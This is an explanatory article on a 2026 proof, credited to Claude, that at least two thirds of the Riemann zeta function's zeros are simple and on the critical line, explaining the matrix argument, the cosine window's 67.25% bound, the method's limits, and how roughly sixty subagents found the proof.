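To obtain C = 4/3, Baluyot and colleagues assumed that all the zeros between heights T and 2T lie in a box of width b/log T, centred on the line. If b shrinks to zero as T grows, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the line. A fixed b can work too:

| Value of b | Box width as a share of the average vertical gap | Simple and on the line, at least |
|---|---|---|
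| 0.001 | 0.02% | 67.25% |
| 0.3185 | 5% | 66.67% |
| 4.2 or more | 67% or more | the method fails |

In an unpublished note from 2024, Brian Conrey proved unconditionally that more than 99.9% of the zeros between T and 2T are in the box with b = 16. Those zeros are close to the line, but the box is about two and a half average gaps wide, which is far too wide for this method. A proportion of 99.9% is also too low for the theorem, which assumes that every zero is in the box, although a sufficiently strong limit on the number of exceptions would be enough.

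In *Pair Correlation Conjecture for the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta-function I*, Goldston, Lee and colleagues (2025) assumed the pair correlation conjecture, stated only in terms of the zeros' heights, and assumed nothing about their real parts. They deduced that 100% of the zeros, in the limit, are simple and on the critical line. Gallagher and Mueller had shown in 1978 that the conjecture implies that 100% of the zeros are simple. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but their method didn't need it.

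The method starts from an unconditional formula, based on work by Selberg and Fujii, for an average count of pairs of zeros at equal or nearby heights. The pair correlation conjecture gives the contribution from pairs at different heights, and subtracting it leaves the pairs at equal heights. To leading order there are only N of these, which is the minimum because every zero pairs with itself. Thus C is 1, and 2 − C is 100%.

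In March 2026, Goldston and Suriajaya's *Zeta Zeros in a Narrow Vertical Box* gave a simpler proof of the two-thirds result for a box with b shrinking to zero. They returned to the Fejér kernel and used a bound that Selberg published in 1946 to show that the kernel barely changes so close to the line. Their proof needs no numerical computation and uses only ingredients from papers published in 1946, 1973 and 1978. They concluded that mathematicians could have used pair correlation to detect zeros on the line within a few years of Montgomery's result, had they assumed such a box instead of the Riemann hypothesis.

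But they couldn't remove the assumption altogether. Selberg's methods do give an unconditional value for C, but it is much larger than 2, so 2 − C is negative and the bound is useless. The problem was still open in 2025, when Goldston and Suriajaya wrote that if someone could remove the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's proof, it would follow that two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the critical line. Claude proved this in August 2026 with a matrix inequality that doesn't require the individual terms to be non-negative.

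## How does Claude's proof work?

Claude's proof encodes the zeros between heights T and 2T in one large matrix. The zeros limit how many positive eigenvalues the matrix can have, and the primes determine the sum of the squares of its eigenvalues. An inequality relating these quantities shows that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the critical line. Unlike Montgomery's argument, Claude's keeps every term in the sum over pairs of zeros, so the signs of the terms don't matter.

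From here on, N is the number of zeros between T and 2T, counted with multiplicity, and L is log(T/2π). The equations leave out errors that become negligible compared with N as T grows.

### The numbers that describe a matrix

The matrices in the proof are square tables of real numbers that are symmetric about the diagonal. These are the simplest Hermitian matrices. Take the one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Multiplying the vector (1, 1) by this matrix gives (3, 3), which is 3 times the original. Multiplying (1, −1) gives (−1, 1), which is −1 times the original. The factors 3 and −1 are the matrix's eigenvalues. The proof uses four numbers that depend only on the eigenvalues:

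- The rank is the number of eigenvalues that aren't zero, which is 2 in this example.
- The positive index is the number of positive eigenvalues, which is 1.
- The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 3 − 1 = 2.
- The squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm, written ‖·‖², is the sum of their squares, which is 9 + 1 = 10.

The trace and the squared norm can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues. The trace is also the sum of the diagonal entries (1 + 1 = 2), and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries (1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10).

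These two numbers limit the others. For example, a matrix with trace 12 and squared norm 16 must have at least nine positive eigenvalues, because if eight numbers add up to 12, their squares add up to at least 18. Claude's first version of the argument used a bound of this kind, which could only prove that half of the zeros lie on the line.

A symmetric matrix also defines a quadratic form. For the example, the form is x² + 4xy + y², which can be written as (x + 2y)² − 3y² or as (3/2)(x + y)² − (1/2)(x − y)². Both expressions have one positive square and one negative square. Sylvester's law of inertia guarantees that every way of writing the form with independent squares has the same number of positive ones, and this number is the positive index.

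### Weil's Hermitian form

Claude's matrix is a finite piece of Weil's Hermitian form, which André Weil built from the zeros. The form acts on test functions, which are smooth and equal zero outside some bounded interval. The Fourier transform f̂(z) of a test function f measures how strongly f oscillates at frequency z, and it is also defined for complex z.

For each zero ρ, let γ = (ρ − 1/2)/i. This turns the critical line into the real number line. A zero on the critical line at height t has γ = t, and a zero at the same height but a distance δ to the right has γ = t − iδ. Its partner to the left has γ = t + iδ, which is the complex conjugate, written γ̄. Weil's form assigns to a test function f the number

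W(f, f) = Σ f̂(γ) · f̂(γ̄)*,

where the sum covers all nontrivial zeros, counted with multiplicity, and the star also means the complex conjugate. For two different test functions, W(f, g) has g in place of the second f.

If a zero is on the line, γ and γ̄ are equal, so its term is |f̂(γ)|², which can't be negative. The two terms from a pair of zeros off the line add up to twice the real part of f̂(γ) · f̂(γ̄)*, which can be positive or negative. For example, if f̂ is 3 at one of the two points and −1 at the other, the pair contributes −6.

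If the Riemann hypothesis holds, W(f, f) is never negative, and if any zero is off the line, some test function makes W(f, f) negative. Proving the hypothesis this way would require showing that the form W is non-negative on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. Claude instead restricted W to a finite family of test functions and counted directions in which it is positive.

The explicit formula gives another way to calculate W, as a sum over prime powers plus known terms. If the test functions are zero outside an interval of length L centred at 0, only prime powers up to e^L appear. Since L is log(T/2π), the sum stops at T/2π, which keeps the calculation within the range where Montgomery's method works.

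### The matrix G

All the test functions come from one fixed function, the window ψ. Claude took its square root, stretched it to length L and called the result φ. Multiplying φ by waves of different frequencies gives the family

f_k(u) = φ(u) · e^(iα_k u), where α_k = T + 2πk/L.

The frequencies α_k run from T to 2T in steps of 2π/L, which is about the average gap between zeros near height T, so there are about as many test functions as zeros. At T = 1,000,000, the step is about 0.52, and there are about 1.91 million test functions for 1.97 million zeros. The ratio of test functions to zeros tends to 1 as T grows.

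The k-th test function, f_k, has Fourier transform φ̂(z − α_k), which peaks near α_k and fades on either side, so f_k is most sensitive to zeros near height α_k. The entry of the matrix G in row j and column k is W(f_j, f_k) divided by a scaling constant.

For each zero, let v be the list of values φ̂(γ − α_k) for all k, suitably scaled. The zero adds to G the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is v_j · v_k, multiplied by the zero's multiplicity. Without the multiplicity factor, the trace of this matrix is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. With this scaling, that sum is exactly 1 for every zero in the critical strip, on the line or off it, if the frequencies continue indefinitely in both directions. Alpöge and Furman prove this with Poisson summation, a standard identity for sums over equally spaced points. The proof works because the step is 2π divided by the length of the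 window.

The frequencies in fact stop at T and 2T, which matters only for zeros near those ends. The trace of G is therefore N, apart from a negligible error. In the first version of the paper, Claude calculated the trace from the primes instead and got the same value.

If the lists v for different zeros were all orthogonal, meaning that their dot products were zero, the eigenvalues from zeros on the line would simply be their multiplicities. But nearby zeros overlap. With a flat window, the dot product for two zeros is

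(sin x)/x, where x = L(γ − γ′)/2.

This is 0 for two zeros one average gap apart, but about 0.64 for two zeros half an average gap apart. Two simple zeros that close together contribute eigenvalues of about 1.64 and 0.36 instead of 1 and 1. Many zeros are this close to a neighbour, so the multiplicities can't be read directly from the eigenvalues.

Zeros outside the range from T to 2T also contribute to G. Claude kept those within √T of the range, which are too few to affect the proportion, and showed that the combined effect of the rest shrinks to zero. This requires φ to fall smoothly to zero at its ends. If φ stopped abruptly, the contributions of distant zeros would fade too slowly for the proof, especially if those zeros were off the line. The smoothed ends have a fixed width while the window's length L grows, so they don't change the final constants.

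### What the zeros contribute

Claude split the matrix into two parts, G = P + Q. P contains the contributions of the zeros on the critical line, and Q contains those of the off-line pairs.

For a zero on the line, v is a list of real numbers. The quadratic form of its table is (v · x)², so the table has one positive eigenvalue and the rest are zero. P is a sum of such tables, so it has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank is at most the number of distinct zeros on the line.

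For an off-line zero, v is complex. Write it as a + ib, where a and b are lists of real numbers. The zero's partner has the list a − ib, and when the two tables are added, the imaginary parts cancel. For a pair of simple zeros, this leaves the quadratic form

2(a · x)² − 2(b · x)².

Each off-line pair therefore contributes one positive square and one negative square. If there are K pairs, the positive index of Q is at most K. This is because any space with more than K dimensions contains a nonzero x that satisfies all K conditions a · x = 0, one for each pair. Only the negative squares remain at that x, so Q's form can't be positive in every direction of the space.

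This count doesn't depend on how far the zeros are from the line, or on how much their lists overlap. The eigenvalues themselves do depend on the distance. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* works out the eigenvalues of a pair that doesn't overlap with any other zeros. On the scale used here, a simple pair has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. With a flat window and zeros a distance δ from the line,

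c = sinh(δL)/(δL),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. When T is a trillion, a pair with real parts 0.7 and 0.3 has eigenvalues of about 17.9 and −15.9. But the pair still adds only 2 to the trace and only one positive eigenvalue.

In 2000, Enrico Bombieri observed that the number of negative eigenvalues of a finite piece of Weil's form, called its negative index, equals the number of pairs of zeros off the critical line that the piece detects. Claude's proof instead uses the positive index and the rank. Alpöge and Furman credit Bombieri with his observation and say they know of no earlier work that combined the positive index and the rank with a sum over pairs of zeros.

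### What the primes contribute

The proof also needs the squared norm of G. With a flat window, this is the sum of ((sin x)/x)² over all pairs of zeros, where x is complex if the two zeros have different real parts. Apart from the smoothing, this is the sum that Montgomery evaluated under the Riemann hypothesis and Aryan evaluated without it. Claude calculated it from the primes, which requires no information about the individual terms.

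The explicit formula replaces the sum over zeros by an integral against a density. At height τ, this density is

ν(τ) = (1/2π) log(τ/2π) − (1/π) Σ Λ(n) n^(−1/2) cos(τ log n),

plus a term that is negligible at these heights. The sum covers prime powers up to T/2π. The logarithm gives the average density of the zeros, and each prime power adds a wave to it. The squared norm of G is then approximately

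∬ ((sin y)/y)² ν(τ) ν(τ′) dτ dτ′, where y = L(τ − τ′)/2

and both heights run from T to 2T.

Multiplying out the two densities gives three kinds of terms:

- **Average density times average density.** The density is about L/2π, and the integral of ((sin y)/y)² over τ′ is 2π/L. Integrating over τ as well gives T × (L/2π)² × 2π/L = TL/2π, which is approximately N.
- **Average density times a prime wave.** The wave is positive about as often as it is negative, so these terms nearly cancel.
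- **Prime wave times prime wave.** When the two prime powers are the same, the waves reinforce each other. These terms add up to T/(πL²) times the sum of Λ(n)²(L − log n)/n, which is about L³/6. The result is TL/6π, or N/3.

Products of waves from different prime powers also appear, but they largely cancel, as in Montgomery's calculation. Claude used an inequality that Montgomery and Robert Vaughan published in 1974 to show that these products add up to at most a constant multiple of T. Since N grows like T log T, their total becomes negligible compared with N, although slowly.

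The squared norm is therefore N + N/3 = (4/3)N. This calculation doesn't use the Riemann hypothesis or any other assumption about where the zeros are. Together with the trace, it gives

tr G = N and ‖G‖² = (4/3)N.

### The rank–trace inequality

The remaining step is a statement about matrices that has nothing to do with primes or zeros. Let P be a Hermitian matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and let Q be a Hermitian matrix of the same size with at most b positive eigenvalues. Then

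rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖².

If Q is zero, this follows from the fact that (p − 1)² is never negative, so p² ≥ 2p − 1 for every real number p. Adding this up over the nonzero eigenvalues of P gives ‖P‖² ≥ 2 tr P − rank P, which is the inequality without Q. Montgomery's argument applied p² ≥ 2p − 1 to the multiplicities of zeros, which, unlike the eigenvalues of P, are always whole numbers.

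Similarly, (q − 2)² ≥ 0 gives q² ≥ 4q − 4, which is where the 4s in the inequality come from. This bound suits the positive eigenvalues of Q because it is an equality at q = 2, and a double zero or a very close off-line pair has an eigenvalue of 2.

The difficulty is that P and Q can partly cancel. Suppose that in some direction P has the eigenvalue 3 and Q has the eigenvalue −2. Their squares add up to 13, but P + Q has the eigenvalue 1, whose square is also 1. Negative eigenvalues of Q can therefore make the squared norm of P + Q much smaller than that of P. But they also reduce the trace of Q, which the inequality multiplies by 4, and this more than makes up for the cancellation. In this example, the right side of the inequality is 6 − 8 − 0 − 1 = −3, which is below P's rank of 1.

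The full proof begins by writing Q as Q₊ − Q₋, which separates its positive and negative eigenvalues. Neither Q₊ nor Q₋ has a negative eigenvalue, and they act in perpendicular directions. Expanding the square gives

‖P + Q‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖Q₊‖² + ‖Q₋‖² + 2 tr(PQ₊) − 2 tr(PQ₋).

The term 2 tr(PQ₊) can't be negative, so leaving it out only makes the right side smaller. The last term measures the cancellation. To limit it, Claude used von Neumann's trace inequality. Let p₁, p₂, … be the eigenvalues of P and n₁, n₂, … those of Q₋, both in decreasing order. Then

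tr(PQ₋) ≤ p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …

In other words, the trace of the product is greatest when the largest eigenvalues are in the same direction. If P has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and Q₋ has eigenvalues 2 and 0, the trace of their product is at most 6, however the directions are arranged. It follows that

‖P‖² − 2 tr(PQ₋) + ‖Q₋‖² ≥ Σ (p_i − n_i)².

Let r be the rank of P. For the first r terms of the sum, (p_i − n_i)² is at least 2(p_i − n_i) − 1. In the remaining terms p_i is zero, so each term is n_i², which is at least 0. The sum is therefore at least

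2 tr P − r − 2 tr Q₋,

and so also at least 2 tr P − r − 4 tr Q₋. Finally, Q₊ has at most b nonzero eigenvalues, and q² ≥ 4q − 4 for each of them, so ‖Q₊‖² is at least 4 tr Q₊ − 4b. Adding the two bounds and using tr Q = tr Q₊ − tr Q₋ gives

‖P + Q‖² ≥ 2 tr P − r + 4 tr Q − 4b.

Moving r to the left and the squared norm to the right gives the rank–trace inequality.

Alpöge and Furman sketch another proof. They keep P fixed and rotate Q until the squared norm of P + Q is as small as possible. P and Q then have a common set of eigenvectors, so the problem splits into separate inequalities between ordinary numbers, and each holds because a square can't be negative.

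Anthropic attributes much of the proof's success to treating the positive and negative directions together, without requiring the quadratic form to be diagonal. The rank–trace inequality applies to the whole matrix, including the overlaps between zeros.

### From the inequality to two thirds

Applying the inequality to the original split, with all the zeros on the line in P, gives a bound for the number of distinct zeros on the line. To count simple zeros, Claude moved the multiple ones from P to Q. Let

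- S be the number of simple zeros on the line;
- D be the number of distinct points on the line with multiplicity 2 or more;
- K be the number of off-line pairs.

P now contains only the simple zeros on the line. Its rank and trace are both at most S, because each of these zeros adds at most 1 to each. Each multiple zero and each off-line pair adds one positive square to Q, so the positive index of Q is at most D + K, which can serve as b.

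Since tr Q = tr G − tr P, the rank–trace inequality becomes

S ≥ 4 tr G − 2 tr P − 4(D + K) − ‖G‖².

Replacing tr P by S, which is at least as large, gives

S ≥ 4 tr G − 2(S + 2D + 2K) − ‖G‖².

The expression in brackets is at most N, because each simple zero counts once towards N and each multiple zero or off-line pair counts at least twice. Inserting the values of the trace and the squared norm gives

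S ≥ 4N − 2N − (4/3)N = (2/3)N.

So at least two thirds of the zeros between T and 2T are simple and on the critical line, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as a share of those zeros as T grows. Adding up the ranges from T/2 to T, from T/4 to T/2 and so on gives the same proportion for all the zeros up to T.

The bound for distinct zeros comes from the same inequality. Before using N, it can be rearranged as

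3S + 4D + 4K ≥ 4N − (4/3)N = (8/3)N.

Subtracting S + 2D + 2K ≤ N from this gives 2(S + D + K) ≥ (5/3)N, so S + D + K is at least (5/6)N. Each off-line pair contains two distinct zeros, so the total number of distinct zeros is S + D + 2K, which is also at least (5/6)N.

### An example with 12 zeros

The two-thirds bound is the best that this inequality can give from the trace and squared norm alone. Take the earlier example of 12 zeros on the line, made up of eight simple zeros and two double ones. If none of their lists overlap, G has eight eigenvalues equal to 1 and two equal to 2, so its trace is 12 and its squared norm is 16. The proof then guarantees at least

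4 × 12 − 2 × 12 − 16 = 8

simple zeros on the line, which is exactly the right number. It also guarantees (4 × 12 − 12 − 16)/2 = 10 distinct zeros, which is right too.

Suppose each double zero is now replaced by an off-line pair extremely close to the line. The eigenvalues of each pair are 1 + c and 1 − c, where c is almost exactly 1, so they are almost exactly 2 and 0. The trace is still 12 and the squared norm is still 16, up to a tiny error, so the guaranteed number of simple zeros on the line is still eight. This is again the right number, although the other four zeros are now off the line. The bound for distinct zeros is still 10, but it is no longer exact because there are now 12 distinct zeros.

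The table also includes two other arrangements, again with no overlaps between different points or pairs. In one, both points of each off-line pair are 1/L from the line, so their real parts are about 0.54 and 0.46 when T is a trillion.

| Arrangement of 12 zeros | Squared norm | Simple and on the line: guaranteed | Simple and on the line: actual | Distinct: guaranteed | Distinct: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
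| 12 simple on the line | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 simple and 2 double on the line | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 simple on the line, 2 pairs extremely close to it | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 8 simple on the line, 2 pairs at distance 1/L | 17.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.2 | 12 |

Moving the pairs further from the line increases the squared norm and weakens the guarantee. But the primes fix the squared norm at four thirds of the number of zeros, which is 16 for 12 zeros, so the last arrangement can't be typical of the actual zeros. An arrangement with all 12 zeros in off-line pairs can't be typical either, because the rank–trace inequality would then require a squared norm of at least 24.

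Overlaps between different zeros also increase the squared norm. If all the zeros are simple and on the line, pairing each zero with itself contributes N to the squared norm, and the remaining N/3 comes from these overlaps. The proof can't distinguish them from double zeros or very close off-line pairs, so it guarantees only two thirds.

### How the cosine window gives 67.25%

The only part of the calculation that can still be adjusted is the window. As Pearce-Crump notes, the strength of the bound depends only on this choice. For a general window ψ, defined between −1/2 and 1/2, the squared norm of G is R × N, where

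R = [∫ ψ(s)² ds + ∬ |s − t| ψ(s) ψ(t) ds dt] / (∫ ψ(s) ds)².

The first integral in the numerator comes from the average density of the zeros, and the double integral comes from the primes. For a flat window with ψ = 1, these are 1 and 1/3, so R is 4/3. Repeating the derivation with R in place of 4/3 shows that the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line is at least 2 − R and the proportion of distinct zeros is at least (3 − R)/2, so a smaller R improves both bounds.

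The double integral is smaller if more of the window's weight is near the middle, because |s − t| is then smaller on average. But concentrating the weight makes the first integral larger compared with the denominator. At the best compromise, the expression

ψ(s) + ∫ |s − t| ψ(t) dt

has the same value for every s in the window. Differentiating it twice gives ψ″ + 2ψ = 0, and the symmetric solution is the cosine arch ψ(s) = cos(√2·s), Montgomery and Taylor's window.

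The constant value of that expression is about 1.2196, and the integral of the cosine window is about 0.9187. Dividing the first number by the second gives R, which is about 1.3275. Replacing the flat window with the cosine window raises the average density's contribution from 1 to about 1.006 and lowers the primes' contribution from 0.333 to about 0.321.

With this value of R, at least 2 − 1.3275 = 67.25% of the zeros are simple and on the line, and at least (3 − 1.3275)/2 = 83.62% are distinct. Lamzouri explains that his proof, which doesn't use a finite matrix, leads to the same minimisation problem and therefore to the same constants. Alpöge and Furman cite a 2017 theorem by Carneiro, Chandee, Littmann and Milinovich which shows that no other window gives better constants.

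## How far can the method go?

Claude's argument gives the same constants for a family of functions related to the zeta function, and higher constants for the derivative of a modified zeta function. For the zeta function, the argument is already close to its limit. No argument that uses only the same information about pairs of zeros can guarantee that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple and on the critical line, or prove the Riemann hypothesis.

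### Other functions

A Dirichlet L-function is a sum like the one for zeta, but with a coefficient χ(n) in each term:

L(s, χ) = χ(1) + χ(2)/2^s + χ(3)/3^s + …

The coefficients χ(n) repeat with some period q and satisfy χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n). Each is either 0 or a complex number of absolute value 1. For example, one such function with q = 4 is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. The function is primitive if its coefficients don't come from a shorter period.

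In the explicit formula for the L-function of a Dirichlet character χ modulo q, Λ(n)χ(n) replaces Λ(n). The main terms of the squared norm depend only on the absolute values of these coefficients, which change only when n is a power of one of the finitely many primes dividing q. The rest of the proof carries over with the same constants, 67.25% and 83.62%. The best earlier figures for a single Dirichlet L-function were about 41.7% of zeros on the line and 40.7% simple, close to those for zeta.

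This holds for a fixed q as the height T grows. If q also grows, like T^θ, there are more zeros up to the same height but no more usable primes. A heuristic calculation in the first version of Alpöge and Furman's paper, which Claude signed, gives a guarantee of 27.8% at θ = 1/2 and none beyond about θ = 0.82.

Averaging over many Dirichlet L-functions gives higher percentages. In the 21 August version, Alpöge and Furman report that at least 81.1% of the zeros are simple and on the line, and 90.5% are distinct, in a weighted average over all primitive functions with periods up to a large bound. Products of different primes cancel more completely in the average, so the calculation can include more primes. An individual function could still fall below the average. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis for every Dirichlet L-function, *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) gives a weighted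 average of 93.5% for simple zeros.

The method also works for the derivative of ξ, the completed zeta function. ξ is zeta multiplied by standard factors that make ξ(s) equal to ξ(1 − s) and leave only the nontrivial zeros. With a flat window, the method shows that at least 85.8% of the derivative's zeros are simple and on the critical line, and a better window raises this to 86.9%. Conrey had proved 79.9% in 1989, and Farmer, Gonek and Lee had obtained 85.8% for simple zeros in 2014 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Wu had already proved that almost 87% are on the line, but not that they are simple.

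These figures are higher because differentiation tends to even out the gaps between zeros, so fewer zeros overlap strongly in the matrix. With a flat window, the squared norm is about 1.14 times the number of zeros, compared with 1.33 for zeta.

The method gives nothing for L-functions of degree two, such as those of elliptic curves. The degree is the number of factors a typical prime contributes to the function's product formula, so zeta and Dirichlet L-functions have degree one. A degree-two function has about twice as many zeros at the same height, but the calculation can still use primes only up to about T. This limits the length of the window, so there are only about N/2 test functions for N zeros.

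The matrix then has N/2 eigenvalues that add up to N. Their squares add up to at least 2N, with equality when every eigenvalue is 2. For any window, the last step of the proof therefore gives a lower bound of at most 4N − 2N − 2N = 0 for the number of simple zeros on the line. With a flat window, the bound is −N/6.

Assuming the full pair correlation conjecture removes this obstacle. Nguyen (2026) assumed a version of it, along with other conjectures, and deduced in *Pair Correlation Conjecture for the Zeros of Artin L-functions I* that 100% of the zeros are simple and on the critical line for a class of L-functions that can have any degree.

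### The ceiling at 68.2%

The cosine window is the best choice for Claude's inequality. A different inequality might do better with the same information, but Alpöge and Furman show that it couldn't do much better. Their result covers any rule that uses only the average density of the zeros and their pair correlation up to Fourier support 1, and that doesn't overestimate the proportion of simple zeros on the line, however the zeros are arranged.

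Other arrangements with the same density and pair correlation, but a smaller proportion of simple zeros on the line, would limit every such rule at once. A rule must give the same answer for them as for the zeros of zeta. Since it can't overestimate, that answer is at most the proportion in those arrangements.

The earlier example of eight simple and two double zeros does this for the trace and squared norm from a flat window. A rule that combines many windows uses more information, so an arrangement that defeats it must match the data from every window.

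A computer optimisation produced random arrangements that do so almost exactly. They repeat after 256 average gaps, and on average 68.18% of their zeros are simple and on the line. Their pair correlation agrees with Montgomery's formula to within 10^(−39) at 255 sample points, and a further inequality constrains it between those points.

Eric Easley, who directed the work on the Lean proof, established this ceiling, and Stephen McAleer sharpened it. Part of the numerical evidence comes from interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. Lean doesn't check that part, but the theorem about zeta doesn't depend on it.

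Claude's 67.25% is therefore less than one percentage point below the most that this information can give. Higher figures by the same route would need pair correlation on a wider support. The first version of the paper gives rough values, and the last column here converts them into primes:

| Simple and on the line | Fourier support needed | Largest primes needed when T is a trillion |
|---|---|---|
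| 70% | 1.04 | about 3 trillion |
| 80% | 1.26 | about 1,300 trillion |
| 90% | 1.70 | about 250 billion billion |

### Why the next step needs pairs of primes

The Montgomery–Vaughan inequality bounds the products of waves from different prime powers by a constant multiple of X, the largest prime power used. This bound is small enough when X is about T. If X is T^1.26, the bound becomes much larger than the main term as T grows, so it no longer helps.

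The difficulty would remain even with a better inequality, because products from neighbouring primes hardly cancel, as in Montgomery's calculation beyond support 1. When T is a trillion and X is T^1.26, the product from two primes near the top of the range makes less than a sixth of a turn if the primes differ by less than about 1,300. The total therefore depends on how many such pairs there are.

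The Hardy–Littlewood conjectures predict these numbers. For each even number h, they give a formula for how many primes p up to a given size have p + h also prime. The case h = 2 would imply that there are infinitely many twin primes. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis doesn't give these counts.

Claude also considered the sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues, which would describe the matrix in more detail. The available calculation for k-th powers works only if the window is shorter than 2/k of its full length. Fourth powers would need a window shorter than half the full length, which leaves fewer than N/2 test functions and so guarantees nothing. Cubes allow a window of up to two thirds of the full length, but Claude found that they don't improve the bound on their own.

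If mathematicians could evaluate the fourth powers at full length, the guaranteed proportion would rise to 13/18, or about 72.2%. The proportion can exceed 68.2% because this calculation uses more than pair correlation. Evaluating every power would raise it to 100%, but even evaluating the fourth powers depends on unproved statements of the Hardy–Littlewood type.

### Why it couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis

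A proportion of 100% would still allow infinitely many exceptions, and the method can't exclude them because it determines each quantity only up to an error that shrinks as a share of N. There are about 4.2 trillion zeros between heights of one and two trillion. If we ignore the unknown constant in the error, the factor log log T / log T makes the error about 500 billion zeros.

As T grows, the error tends to zero as a share of the zeros, but the number of zeros that could go undetected within it keeps growing. A single pair of zeros off the critical line would be far too small a change to affect the result.

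This supports Maynard's judgement that these approaches offered no pathway to the hypothesis, but he also told Howlett in the same interview that the result seemed to provide a new idea that the problem had needed. He was speaking in August, three months before Alpöge released the proof of the hypothesis, and his comment was about these methods, not about whether a proof was possible.

### Functions for which the hypothesis is false

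The Davenport–Heilbronn functions and some Epstein zeta functions are useful test cases because they resemble zeta but have zeros off the critical line. Any apparent proof of the Riemann hypothesis that works equally well for them must contain a mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude instructed its subagents to run tests on cases of this kind.

The standard Davenport–Heilbronn function is a combination of two Dirichlet L-functions with period 5, whose coefficients repeat the pattern 1, 0.284, −0.284, −1, 0. It has the same kind of symmetry about the critical line as zeta but no product over primes. Such a product would require the coefficient at 6 to equal the coefficient at 2 times the coefficient at 3, but the coefficient at 6 is 1 and the other two multiply to about −0.08.

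An Epstein zeta function is the sum of 1/Q(m, n)^s over all pairs of whole numbers except (0, 0), where Q is a quadratic expression such as m² + 5n². The relevant cases have class number greater than 1, meaning at least two essentially different expressions share the same discriminant. These functions don't have a product over primes either. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn showed that some of them have infinitely many zeros with real part greater than 1, and so outside the critical strip.

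Claude's paper contradicts itself about these functions. All three August versions say that the proof's inputs hold for them. But a remark in the first version says that the estimate from the primes fails for functions of the Davenport–Heilbronn type and that the resulting bound is empty. In the first and third versions, the appendix on the proof's discovery also says that their coefficients "grow too fast for the mean-value step".

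The second account is correct. The symmetry and an explicit formula carry over to the Davenport–Heilbronn function, but the numbers that replace Λ(n) can be nonzero even when n isn't a prime power. For example, Λ(6) is zero, but the number that replaces it is about 1.94.

These numbers, the coefficients of the series −F′/F, also grow. The series diverges at any zero of F with real part above 1, where it would converge if its coefficients were as small as Λ(n). The sum of their squares up to x therefore grows at least as fast as a power of x with exponent greater than 1, compared with x log x for zeta. The bound on products of different terms is proportional to this sum, so it outgrows the main term. The Epstein functions present a further obstacle because they have as many zeros as degree-two L-functions.

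The proof does use the product over primes, which keeps its coefficients small, so Claude's statement about the inputs can't explain why the theorem has no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis. The conclusion is still right, because the proof can't detect zeros off the critical line if their share of all zeros tends to zero.

The test cases provide only weak evidence that the proof is correct. When a subagent ran the argument on them, its lower bound on the number of zeros on the line was so low that it was trivially true. A bound above the true number would have exposed a mistake.

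Even for these functions, it might be true that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the line. *Regular Arithmetic Functions, Volume I* (2026) describes a computation of 2,147 zeros of the Davenport–Heilbronn function. Of these, 176, or about one in twelve, are off the line. Montgomery conjectured that for suitable combinations of L-functions the share on the line tends to 100%. Bombieri and Hejhal proved this, but their proof assumes the Riemann hypothesis for each L-function involved and a further statement about the gaps between its zeros.

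Applying the method to each L-function separately avoids the empty bound, since each has its own product over primes. *Isolated zeros of the Riemann zeta function and zeros of linear combinations* (Lamzouri, 2026) does this for combinations of two Dirichlet L-functions, including the Davenport–Heilbronn function, and proves that at least 31% of their zeros are on the critical line. The previous unconditional figure was less than one in 100 million.

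## How did sixty agents find the proof?

Two of Claude's roughly 60 subagents came up with the ideas behind the theorem. The first, E2, proved that at least half of the zeros are on the critical line. About twelve hours later, the second, E2-pairs, raised this to two thirds. The main instance of Claude had suggested a different approach to each, and neither suggestion worked.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The most detailed record is *How the one-half result was found*, an annotated transcript of E2's run. Claude also wrote a longer history of the whole search from the logs, and no human edited it. The logs contain commands, files and messages, but not the model's private reasoning.

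### The two sessions

Claude worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting the model run commands, edit files and start other instances of itself. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes two sessions. In the first, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis, none of which worked. In the second, it spent a day and a half coordinating the subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. Together, the sessions used 31 million output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes.

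The first session took place about ten days before the second. According to Anthropic's history, about a thousand short-lived agents proposed ideas and tried to refute them. They left a file of 106 surviving ideas, presumably out of the 650. When the second session began, the main instance read the file and concluded that none of the 106 was even a partial proof. Each was a reworded known theorem, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a numerical check that proved nothing, or close to a tautology. From then on, it used the file only as a list of ideas for subagents to avoid.

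In the first version of the paper, Claude wrote that it had obtained the mathematics in "a single interactive session". The post describes two sessions, but the accounts are consistent because nothing in the proof comes from the first session. The 31 million tokens cover both sessions, so finding the proof took fewer than that.

The second session lasted 54 hours. Claude finished the final draft of the paper after about 38 hours, which matches the post's "day and a half".

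### What the subagents did

The main instance, which Anthropic calls the coordinator, did almost no mathematics itself. It gave each subagent a written brief, read its reply, and decided what to start next. Each subagent could see only its brief and the files listed there, not the other subagents' work or the conversation with Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who ran the session.

The post divides the 60 subagents into five groups. The session history has a finer breakdown, which shows what these groups contain:

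| Group in the post | Number | Breakdown in the session history |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the key ideas | 2 | E2 and E2-pairs |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 | 6 whose work was useful to the paper but not part of the proof; 7 that produced other results |
| Tried and failed to develop new ideas | 30 | 28 failed attempts; 2 cancelled before they began |
| Checked arguments | 13 | 8 on this theorem; 5 on other claims |
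| Helped write the paper | 2 | 1 writer; 1 that searched the literature |

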